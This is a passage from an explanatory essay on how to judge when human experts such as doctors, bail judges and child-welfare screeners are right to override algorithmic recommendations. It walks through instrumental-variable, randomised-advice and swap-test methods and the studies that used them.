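The distinction can change the verdict. Suppose the contraindication in Case A is severe in 100 patients and mild in the other 100. With the treatment, 10% of the severe cases and 70% of the mild ones would do well. Without it, 60% of each group would. Overriding helps the severe cases by 50 points and harms the mild ones by 10, so Price's 200 overrides help by 20 points on average. Now suppose there is one other doctor, who overrides only in the severe cases. That doctor's success rate is 85%, Price's is 84%, and the instrumental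 estimate is −10 points per override.

This answer is correct for the 100 mild cases, and from it the hospital has learned that Price should override somewhat less. It does not show that overrides do harm in general or justify a complete ban, which would also affect the severe cases that the comparison does not cover. To evaluate a complete ban, the hospital would need a doctor who overrides almost nobody, or an estimate of what such a doctor's results would be.

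### Strict and lenient judges in New York

Bail gave researchers an unusually good opportunity to use these ideas, because which judge hears a case often depends on who is on shift. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues established the comparison between bail judges and an algorithm in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; published in a journal in 2018). They trained the algorithm to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court, using data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They built it after the judges had made their decisions, so judges who deviated from its predictions were not overriding it.

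The judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges might have misjudged the risk, or they might have known it and accepted it. To distinguish these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency. If judges ranked defendants as the algorithm did and differed only in how much risk they would accept, the stricter judges would jail everyone the lenient judges would jail, plus the riskiest of the rest.

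The stricter judges did not choose their additional detentions in order of predicted risk. The second most lenient group could have made all of its additional detentions by jailing the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of them came from that part of the distribution. This alone doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because they might have had private reasons to think that some apparently safe defendants were dangerous. But the outcomes count against that explanation. The stricter judges' detention rate was 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient group's, and this reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing the same number in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 32.9%.

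This comparison avoids the selective labels problem because it starts with people whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are in the data, and then tries to determine which of them it would have been best to jail as well. Kleinberg and colleagues also present evidence against one possible objection, that the most lenient judges were unusually good at screening out dangerous people before the algorithm took over.

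Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known estimates are less secure. They estimate that the algorithm would cut failures to appear by about 25% at the judges' release rate, or could jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The algorithm would release some defendants whom the judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those defendants' outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This assumes no unmeasured confounding, although the researchers report qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see.

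### Overrides at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges who did see an algorithm's recommendation, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges worked in rotating shifts, and the choice of judge was close to random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18% of recommendations.

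To set aside overrides that reflect only a preference for a different release rate, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct means missing court or being arrested for a new crime. The measure is

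Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but draws the line elsewhere gets a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means that her ranking led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, and a negative one means that it led to less. Reading Δ as a measure of skill assumes that preventing misconduct is all the judge was trying to do, which is what the law in this city requires.

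The data show M for the judge but not for the algorithm, because judges jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released. If an analyst uses only those whom the judges did release, the comparison gives Δ plus a selection term:

selection term = misconduct rate of everyone below the risk cut-off − misconduct rate of those below it whom judges released

The first rate depends on what everyone below the cut-off would do if released. When judges are good at spotting the dangerous people among those with low scores, the people they release are safer than the group as a whole, so the algorithm looks better than it is and the judges look worse. When judges jail the wrong people, the bias favours the judges.

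A judge who released everyone below the cut-off would solve the problem, as Dr Quinn did for the 1,000 patients. With random assignment, her defendants would be typical of all judges' defendants, and none of their outcomes would be missing. In the data, judges' overall release rates run from just above 70% to over 95%. For each cut-off, Angelova and colleagues plot each judge's release rate below it against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then draw a straight line through the points and read off its value at 100%. This gives a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommends releasing. Repeating this for many cut-offs yields the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) had used random assignment of judges in a similar way to measure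 discrimination.

The method doesn't need monotonicity, because a judge's skill at ranking defendants doesn't matter at a release rate of 100%. A skilled judge and an unskilled one who both release everybody will have the same misconduct rate. Release rates near 100% also leave little room for error. If a judge releases 95% of defendants and 14% of those commit misconduct, the rate for her whole caseload must be between 13.3% and 18.3%, whatever the jailed 5% would have done. If she released 70% and the same 14% of those committed misconduct, the range would be 9.8% to 39.8%.

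The method assumes that the average relationship between release rates and misconduct rates continues to hold at the highest release rates. That could fail if the most lenient judges were also unusually good or bad at predicting misconduct, because the relationship might then change at release rates where few judges provide data.

The results suggest it was wise not to assume monotonicity. If all judges ranked defendants the same way, judges with the same release rate would have the same misconduct rate. But a judge at the 90th percentile had a misconduct rate 6.6 percentage points higher than one at the 10th. Misconduct should also rise with the release rate if more lenient judges were simply adding riskier people, but it did not.

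On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at their existing release rates, an increase of 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The 70% estimate is the least certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The average misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if the judges had released everyone.

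This conclusion depends much more on random assignment than on the straight line. Without using random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could only assume that either none or all of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, which put the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and assumed the worst about the remaining defendants, the share was still at least 87%. A curved fit gave a lower misconduct rate for the whole population, 13.5% instead of 14.7%, which would make the judges look worse.

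Angelova and colleagues published a version of the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. Its abstract repeats the 90% and 10% figures and describes most judges' overrides as no better than random. The other figures come from their 2023 working paper.

The differences between judges also look real. Judges whose results were 1 point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of their cases were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. Angelova and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how judges use private information, since the better and worse judges used the recorded facts in much the same way. But the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the 10% reliably. A low score also doesn't mean all of a judge's overrides were bad, because Δ combines good and bad ones.

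The exclusion restriction may not hold even here. Angelova and colleagues treat each decision as a choice between release and detention, but judges can also attach conditions to a release. Among defendants with similar risk scores, the better judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If these conditions prevent misconduct, some of the judges' apparent skill in choosing whom to release is the effect of supervision or treatment.

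The judges also had less opportunity than most professionals to learn things that weren't in the file. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted under five minutes. Most of them did worse than the algorithm, but that may be weak evidence that a doctor who has examined the patient would too.

### Cut-offs where the advice changes

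The recommendation can also act as an instrument. Many tools turn a numerical score into advice at a cut-off, and people just above it should be much like people just below. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate falls by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice switches from release to detention. Suppose 12% of all defendants just below the cut-off committed misconduct and 10% of those just above did, counting jailed defendants as committing none. If nothing else changed at the cut-off, the defendants whose release depended on the advice would have a misconduct rate of 2 ÷ 14, or about 14%.

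Often something else also changes at the cut-off. Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where until June 2011 judges saw predictions of risk but no recommendations. A new policy then recommended that they not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges received different advice about defendants just above and just below the cut-off, but they also saw a different label, "high risk" instead of "moderate risk". The label had changed at the same score before the policy, so Albright measured the jump in judges' decisions at the cut-off before and after June 2011 and subtracted the earlier jump from the later one. Lenient decisions rose by around 40% among cases near the cut-off.

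The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some might previously have ignored, so part of the 40% could be due to the predictions. To estimate how much, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice doesn't. Judges' decisions there suggested that they were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the cases where they weren't gives the range of 30–40%.

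These estimates cover only what the judges decided. To find out whether the advice improved those decisions, a researcher would have to compare later misconduct in the same way. Even then, a cut-off is poorly suited to judging overrides, because it measures the effect of treatment only for people whose treatment depends on the advice. Suppose doctors treat 80% of patients just above a cut-off, where the AI recommends treatment, and 50% of those just below, where it doesn't. If the advice never makes a doctor less likely to treat, the comparison describes the 30% whom doctors treat only when the AI recommends it. The 20% whose doctors override the recommendation go untreated on both sides of the cut-off, so their results don't affect the comparison.

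### Why clinical instruments are easier to doubt

In medicine, the usual candidates for an instrument are a doctor's general preference for a treatment and practical circumstances such as staffing. Hospitals observe outcomes for both treated and untreated patients, so they avoid the selective labels problem that makes bail decisions so hard to evaluate. A hospital with many doctors could plot each doctor's success rate against their override rate and extend the line to zero overrides, much as Angelova and colleagues did with release rates. A doctor who overrides only 5% of recommendations would already have a success rate within 5 percentage points of what it would be with no overrides.

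Patients rarely reach doctors by chance. Those with complicated problems may choose a particular specialist, and a ward may give its sickest patients to its most experienced doctor. A doctor who often orders scans may therefore be quick to order them, or may see patients who need them more. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* had to build a statistical model to separate these explanations for imaging. If the record doesn't capture the differences between patients, the analyst still has a problem of private information, but it now concerns who sees whom rather than treatment.

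The exclusion restriction is an even bigger obstacle. A bail judge makes one main decision about a defendant, while an intensive care doctor makes many about each patient. A doctor who starts vasopressin early may also give antibiotics sooner, use less fluid, or call the surgeon more promptly, and any of these could change survival. If survival is 1 percentage point higher among such a doctor's patients for other reasons, and early vasopressin is 10 points more common among them, the estimated effect of starting early will be 10 points too favourable.

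Staffing has the same weakness. When a unit is short-staffed at night, a nurse may take longer to start a recommended drug, for reasons unrelated to any one patient. But the shortage also delays blood tests and reduces monitoring, so the comparison measures the effect of poor staffing as well as that of the drug. In intensive care, several doctors may also look after the same patient during the 120 hours that the OVISS rule covers, so it isn't obvious whose preference to use.

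Radiology is more like the courtroom, because a radiologist often affects a patient mainly by reading a single image. But evidence also shows that radiologists differ widely in skill, so a hospital that found a convincing instrument in radiology would still have to deal with the failure of monotonicity.

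## What does randomising the advice settle?

A hospital that has no convincing instrument can create one by having a computer decide at random, for each patient, whether the doctor sees the AI's recommendation. The doctor then chooses the treatment as usual. The system stores the recommendation even when the doctor doesn't see it, so the analyst knows what the AI advised for every patient. Randomisation makes the two groups of patients alike on average, even in what their doctors know but never write down. If one group does better, showing the advice is the likely reason.

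Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that randomising the advice works even where the law requires a human to make the final decision. It measures the effect of showing the advice, not whether each override was right.

### The same result in Case A and Case B

Suppose the hospital runs this trial on patients with record X, with 1,000 in each group. Doctors who see the recommendation act as before, treating 800 patients and overriding the advice for 200, and 84% of the whole group do well. Doctors who don't see it withhold the treatment from 200 patients of the same kind, and also fail to think of it for another 100 who would have benefited. If 90% of those 100 would have done well with the treatment but only 80% do well without it, the success rate for all 1,000 patients whose doctors don't see the advice is 83%, so showing the advice raises success by 1 percentage point.

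Randomising the advice gives the same result in Case A, where the 200 patients have an unrecorded contraindication, and in Case B, where their doctors worry needlessly about frailty. Doctors in both groups withhold the treatment from these patients, so their outcomes cancel out of the comparison. The hospital learns that it should keep showing the advice, but not whether it should let doctors override it.

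The trial would provide evidence about the overrides if seeing the advice led doctors to drop some of them. If doctors dropped 50 of the 200, the success rate would fall by 1 point in Case A and rise by 1 point in Case B. As with other instruments, the result depends only on the decisions that change.

Because the advice often changes few decisions, these trials have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 83% and 84%, the hospital would need about 21,600 patients in each group. With a few thousand, it would probably find no significant effect, which would not show that the advice was useless.

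### How the unseen outcomes cancel

A hospital can compare the two groups' average outcomes because it observes patients whether or not they got the treatment. Bail is harder because of selective labels. In Dane County, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge gives cash bail to someone who would commit a new crime on a signature bond, or a signature bond to someone who would not.

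The judge can therefore make two kinds of error. One is to give a signature bond to someone who goes on to commit a crime, which is visible in the data. The other is to require cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond, which nobody can observe. The judge's total error rate is thus unknown, with or without the advice.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the trial still reveals the difference between the two error rates. A hypothetical example with 1,000 defendants in each group shows why.

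| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 550 | 570 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 200 | 190 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. N − 550 of these people face cash bail when the advice is hidden, and N − 570 when it is shown, so showing the advice spares 20 of them from cash bail, whatever N is. It also prevents 10 visible errors, so the judge makes 30 fewer errors per 1,000 cases.

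The judge's error rate could be anywhere from 22% to 45% without the advice and from 19% to 42% with it, because N could be from 570 to 800. But whatever N is, the error rate is 3 points lower with the advice.

Some people think it is worse to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and others think the opposite. If an unnecessary cash bail is c times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime, the change in total cost from showing the advice is

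[FN(shown) − FN(hidden)] − c × [TN(shown) − TN(hidden)]

FN (false negatives) is the share of all cases that had both a signature bond and a new crime, and TN (true negatives) is the share of all cases that had a signature bond and no new crime. Both are in the data. D'Amour notes that the result depends only on how the advice changes the number of cases people approve and the number of approvals that end badly, which practitioners often track already.

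The cancellation works only if the advice affects the outcome through the judge's decision alone. Dane County may not have fully met this condition. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that the county's pretrial office normally took the defendant's level of supervision from the tool when the judge saw the advice, and used its own judgment when the advice was hidden. If closer supervision prevents crime, N could differ between the groups and would no longer cancel.

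### What happened in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 943 cases without the tool's advice and 948 with it, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation (standard error 2.0). The judge required cash bail in 25% to 26% of cases in both groups, but for somewhat different people. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the advice and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the advice and 11% with it.

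These changes did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear sign that seeing the advice helped the judge override it correctly, either when the tool recommended cash bail or when it recommended a signature bond. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found tentative evidence that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women and harsher towards men whom the tool rated as risky. The average effect can be near zero even when the advice changes decisions in ways like these.

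The final results also showed little benefit. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report that 28% of defendants whose judges saw the advice were arrested or cited for a new crime, compared with 27% of the others. They found no significant difference in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness either. The advice did change judges' decisions. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the advice was available and 58% when it was not.

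Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely explanations, but are certain of neither. The tool may have ranked risk poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low risk scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If the advice changed about 6% of decisions, and such defendants were equally common among those cases, it could have altered the outcome in only about 3 cases per 1,000, so even a much better tool would have been unlikely to produce a visible benefit.

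Measuring accuracy by what people would do on a signature bond counts cash bail as correct for someone who would commit a crime with or without it, even though the bail would not prevent the crime.

### Why the AI alone is harder to grade

The trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions, so estimating the tool's own accuracy requires comparing its recommendations with the judge's decisions. The two differed in 284 of the 943 cases where the judge did not receive the advice. In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcomes show whether the stricter recommendation was justified. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond, so the outcomes under a signature bond are missing.

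Suppose, for example, that 59 of the 195 people committed a new crime and 136 did not. The tool's advice would then have been right for the 59 and too harsh for the 136. How its errors compare with the judge's would depend on how many of the other 89 were harmless, as shown below.

| Type of error | Tool's errors minus the judge's, in 943 cases |
|---|---|
| Cash bail for a harmless person | 47 to 136 more |
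| Signature bond followed by a new crime | 59 fewer to 30 more |
| Both together | 12 fewer to 166 more |

Even without knowing about the 89, the analyst could say that the tool would impose more unnecessary cash bail, but not that it would make more errors overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real outcomes. Following the tool alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, while the difference in missed crimes was generally not significant. Using both groups narrowed their bounds because the judge gave signature bonds to somewhat different people after seeing the advice.

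The verdict depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. For new crimes of any kind, the judge clearly did better than the tool if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. At lower ratios, neither clearly did better, even when Ben-Michael and colleagues counted an unnecessary cash bail as only a hundredth as bad as a missed crime.

The same method can evaluate an AI that was not in the trial, as long as that AI can run on the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and found that the model also recommended too much cash bail. Llama 3 is far behind the models of 2026, so this result is better evidence that the method is useful than evidence of what current AI could do.

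### How this fits with the other bail study

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm. This is compatible with the finding that the judge in Dane County tended to do better than one.

The two studies concern different places and tools, and the Dane County tool may have been unusually poor at ranking risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues also describe a single judge deciding cases in both groups, whereas Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges, a few of whom beat the algorithm. A good judge in Dane County would not be surprising even if most judges are worse than algorithms.

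I think the most important difference between the two studies is how they compare humans with algorithms. Angelova and colleagues ask how the algorithm would do if it released as many people as the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the tool at its own threshold, where it recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still make more errors because its threshold is too strict.

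Suppose 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit a crime if released on a signature bond. The judge requires cash bail from 250 people, 90 of whom are in that group. The judge makes 320 errors, because 160 people who would commit a crime get a signature bond and 160 who wouldn't must post cash bail. The tool recommends cash bail for 360 people, 130 of whom are in the group, and makes 350 errors, 30 more than the judge. But if it recommended cash bail only for the 250 people it ranks as riskiest, and 100 of them were in the group, it would make 300 errors, 20 fewer than the judge.

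These numbers are invented, so they don't show that a more lenient version of the Dane County tool would beat the judge. One could test that by raising the tool's threshold until it recommended cash bail as often as the judge did, then recalculating the bounds.

### What goes wrong when analysts keep only the followers

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical. The tools they mention include ones that look for weak heart function in electrocardiograms, recognise seizures in newborns and help plan stroke care. When doctors in such a trial ignore much of the advice, randomisation alone does not show how well the tool worked for patients whose doctors followed it. This is because the trial randomised only who saw the advice, and doctors then chose whether to follow it, often using private information.

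In the hospital's trial, 90% of the 800 patients whose doctors saw the advice and followed it do well. An analyst who compares them with all 1,000 patients in the other group, of whom 83% do well, will conclude that the advice raises success by 7 points. The true effect is 1 point. The estimate is too high because the analyst has removed the 200 patients with a contraindication or apparent frailty from one group but left such patients in the other.

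Removing the deviations from both groups doesn't help. Among patients whose doctors did not see the advice, 700 received the recommended treatment anyway, and 90% of them did well. The advice now appears to have no effect, because the analyst has discarded the only patients it could have helped, the 100 who missed out on the treatment when the advice was hidden.

Researchers can safely divide patients by what the AI recommended, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did, because showing or hiding a recommendation doesn't change it. They can also estimate the effect of the decisions that changed. Doctors treated 80% of patients when they saw the advice and 70% when they did not, so dividing the 1-point gain by this 10-point difference gives an average benefit of 10 points among patients whose treatment changed. This is the true figure for those 100 patients, but the method assumes that the advice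 never makes a doctor withhold a treatment they would otherwise have given. It also does not measure the effect of the 200 overrides.

### Randomising the treatment itself

To judge the overrides, the hospital could randomly assign each patient whose doctor wants to override the AI to either the recommended treatment or the doctor's choice. If the doctors agreed to this for all 200 patients, 100 would get the recommended treatment. About 40 of them would do well in Case A and 80 in Case B, compared with 60 of the 100 who went without it. Even with so few patients, a difference of 20 percentage points would usually be large enough to tell the cases apart.

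Randomising the treatment is defensible only when experts are undecided about which option is better for the patient. A doctor who knows of a dangerous contraindication can't ethically assign the drug at random. The doctor would have to be free to exclude patients from the randomisation, and would use private information to do so.

Keeping patients out of the lottery can change the result. In the version of Case A where half of the contraindications are severe and half are mild, doctors might allow the lottery only for the mild cases. The trial would then correctly show that overriding the advice harms those patients, even though the 200 overrides help on balance. The hospital should record how many patients the doctors kept out and not apply the result to them.

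A lottery over bail raises a similar problem, since it could jail someone the judge would have released. A court might more easily justify a lottery that applied to defendants the judge was unsure about detaining and could only make decisions more lenient. This would supply some of the missing outcomes, but again only for the doubtful cases.

### Asking for a second look

A gentler design would leave the final decision with the doctor. When doctors override the advice, the system would ask a random half of them to reconsider. Because the system chooses at random among doctors who have already decided to override, those who get the request should have the same kinds of private information as those who don't.

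Suppose there are 2,000 overrides, and the system asks doctors to reconsider half of them. In 300 of those 1,000 cases, the doctor switches to the recommended treatment. If 60% of patients do well without the request and 66% with it, each switch raised the chance of a good outcome by 20 points on average (6 ÷ 0.3). If only 54% do well with the request, each switch lowered it by 20 points on average.

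These would be the results in Case B and Case A if the overrides that doctors abandoned were typical. They probably wouldn't be, because doctors are more likely to change their minds when they are unsure. The request could also prompt a doctor to re-examine the patient and find another problem, which would improve the outcome for reasons unrelated to the override. An extra message can also delay urgent care or put undue pressure on a doctor who was right the first time. The hospital would therefore need to exclude emergencies and make it easy to confirm the override.

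Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether a more favourable score from a model would help a college applicant. Deliberately showing admissions officers a worse score would have been unfair, so they built two models with similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score to show. The two models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. Across 19,545 applications, a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise the chance of admission.

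A hospital could randomise between two equally good models in the same way. But if doctors responded as little as the admissions officers did, their decisions would hardly change, so the trial would provide almost no evidence about whose judgment was better.

### When people change during the trial

The effect of advice can change as doctors get used to it. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which judges used risk scores less over time. Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review dealt with this problem.

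Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the immediate effect of seeing advice for the first time from the habituation effect, the further change from having seen it all along. The two add up to the global effect, the difference between always and never having the tool. If advice raised success by 4 points at first but habituation lowered it by 5, a short trial could make the tool look beneficial even though it would eventually lower success by 1 point. They also define a skilling effect, the difference between doctors who lose the tool after using it and doctors who never had it.

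Randomising the advice patient by patient can hide these changes because the same doctor sees patients in both groups. Suppose 84% of patients do well before the trial. After months of relying on the AI for half of their patients, the doctors have lost some skill, and now 81% of patients do well without the advice and 83% with it. The trial shows a 2-point gain from the advice, although patients in both groups are doing worse than before.

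Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising doctors instead. Some would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different times. Comparing doctors who have just started with those who have used it throughout gives the habituation effect, and comparing those who have just stopped with those who never used it gives the skilling effect. The design removes the bias in their simulations, but it makes the estimates less precise and requires many doctors. The Dane County trial had only one judge, so it could not have used this design. The earlier analysis of that trial looked for effects carrying over from one case to the next and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that its researchers acknowledged the test might have been too weak to detect them.

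## Can the private information be detected or recorded?

A hospital that can't randomise anything could ask whether its doctors know anything useful that is missing from the record, which is easier than asking whether each override was right. If they don't, their choices among patients with the same record are unrelated to those patients' prospects, so comparing the patients is fair. If they do, the hospital may be able to record what they know, or work out when to leave the decision to them.

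### Swapping judgments between matched cases

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for human decisions that amount to predictions. The analyst pairs cases whose records are identical, or as close as possible, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two human judgments, leaving the outcomes unchanged. Doing this for every pair produces one artificial dataset. The analyst makes about 1,000 of these datasets and counts the wrong predictions in each.

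If the humans used nothing relevant beyond the record, it shouldn't matter which of two identical cases got which judgment, so the real data should contain about as many errors as the swapped data. The p-value is roughly the share of swapped datasets that do at least as well as the real one. A small p-value is evidence against

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Ŷ is the human's judgment. The formula means that, among cases with the same record, the judgment carries no information about the outcome.

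Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients with bleeding in the gut, seen at three emergency departments. The record contained the nine facts used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of how likely such a patient is to need hospital treatment. They counted admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

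In the 1,000 closest pairs, all with identical records, swapping the two decisions changed the number of errors in only 44. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent home the one who didn't. In the other two, they had done the reverse. A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance (p < 0.001).

The doctors passed even though a simple rule was more accurate. They admitted 86% of patients when only about 42% had a bad outcome, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have included nearly as many of the patients who had bad outcomes (98% against 99%). People can have information that a model lacks and still make worse decisions overall, for example by being too cautious.

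A pass therefore shows that no model limited to those nine facts could capture everything the doctors knew, but the rest could still have been in the chart. For example, the score omits blood thinners, which make bleeding worse, but they may well be on the patient's medication list, where a better model could use them. To show that the doctors knew something the chart didn't contain, the analyst would have to match patients on the whole chart, and with hundreds of variables hardly any two patients match. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales badly to such records.

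### When the decision changes the outcome

The test needs comparable outcomes for both cases in a pair, so selective labels can make it unusable. An analyst can't pair a released defendant with a jailed one, because nobody knows what the jailed one would have done if released. The emergency departments largely avoided this problem. The emergency doctor decides only whether to admit a patient, and a specialist usually decides later whether an admitted patient needs a procedure. The hospitals could also see which discharged patients came back.

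Alur and colleagues also assume that the human's decision doesn't affect the outcome, which they call an important limitation. The assumption may not hold perfectly even in their own data. An admitted patient whose bleeding would have stopped at home might get a procedure because a specialist was available, and the admission would then count as correct.

For treatment decisions, the assumption fails completely. Among the 1,000 patients with identical records, suppose we count giving the treatment as a prediction that the patient will do well. If we pair each of the 200 overridden patients with a treated one, we expect about 72 pairs in which only the treated patient does well and 12 in which only the overridden patient does. The doctors pass the test easily in both Case A (the unrecorded contraindication) and Case B (the needless worry about frailty). They would also pass if they knew nothing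 and had picked the 200 patients at random, as long as the treatment raised the success rate from 60% to 90%, because the test would detect only that the treatment works.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) prove in *Discretion in the Loop* that no analysis of records, actions and outcomes alone can establish that an action was expertly targeted. An action is expertly targeted if it helps the person, the human chose it because of information the algorithm lacks, and it helps more because of that information. Their proof constructs two causal models that produce identical data, only one of which contains expertly targeted actions. The swap test can still serve as a screen, because expertly targeted actions should pass it unless two effects happen to cancel exactly. However, some actions that are not expertly targeted will also pass.

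Schechtman and colleagues ran this screen on advisers at Georgia State University, who supported students in a trial of algorithm-assisted advising. Five of the 20 kinds of advice passed, and these made up 67% of the advice given. They describe that share as potentially expertly targeted. This is a generous estimate because it counts every use of the five kinds. They also matched students mainly on what the university knew at enrolment, so a kind of advice could pass because advisers were reacting to last term's poor grades, which an algorithm could also use.

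Three of the five kinds of advice, including advice about problems progressing towards a degree, were associated with worse results. Either the advice did harm or the advisers gave it to students who were already in trouble. The second explanation is more plausible, but Schechtman and colleagues couldn't confirm it from the numbers, so they looked at the advisers' notes. These mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances. One adviser, for instance, drew up a timetable with classrooms close together for a student who couldn't walk far because of a medical condition.

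### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers another way to see whether people notice what a model misses. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative data on the family. For a time, the system misread some of these data, often as zero, and displayed the wrong score.

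De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports. The decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where rejecting a report labelled highest-risk required a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66% of the reports with that label, but 57% of those given it by mistake.

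The workers did use the tool. They investigated 58% of the reports that would have earned the highest-risk label before it was introduced, and 71% afterwards. Outcomes also suggest that they had good reasons for departing from it. Among the reports they investigated with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score had been underestimated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. These outcomes don't cover the reports they turned away.

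Unlike many people who override a model, the workers could look up the family's administrative data themselves, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was a key reason for the result. Much of what the workers noticed may therefore have already been in the record, and a correctly working model would have used it too. The recalculated score is also an imperfect benchmark, because details of some cases had changed by the time of the recalculation. Still, the study gives developers a practical reason to investigate clusters of overrides before retraining on them, because the reward model may be scoring actions correctly for the inputs it receives while those inputs are wrong.

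### Judges compared with models of themselves

Private information can also make decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm and a few did better. To find out what separated the two groups, they trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. Such a model reproduces how a judge usually weighs those facts but leaves out everything else that affects the decisions, including insight and whim.

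The 1,000 patients have identical records, so a model of the doctors could do no better than withhold the treatment from a random 20% of them. If, as before, 80% of the other 800 patients would do well untreated, the model's success rate would be 79.2% in Case A and 85.6% in Case B. The doctors achieve 84% in both cases, so they do better than the model in Case A, where their private information is good, and worse in Case B, where it misleads them. However, the analyst can't calculate the model's success rate from ordinary records. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the equivalent for judges because defendants were assigned to judges almost at random.

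The better judges had clearly less misconduct among the people they released than the model of their decisions would have had, and the worse judges had clearly more. Some of the extra noise in the worse judges' decisions was easy to find. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. They also became much more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

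In a survey, the worse judges said they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges named mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it fits the court data, and a court might use it to help identify facts worth recording.

### Learning from cases on which experts agree

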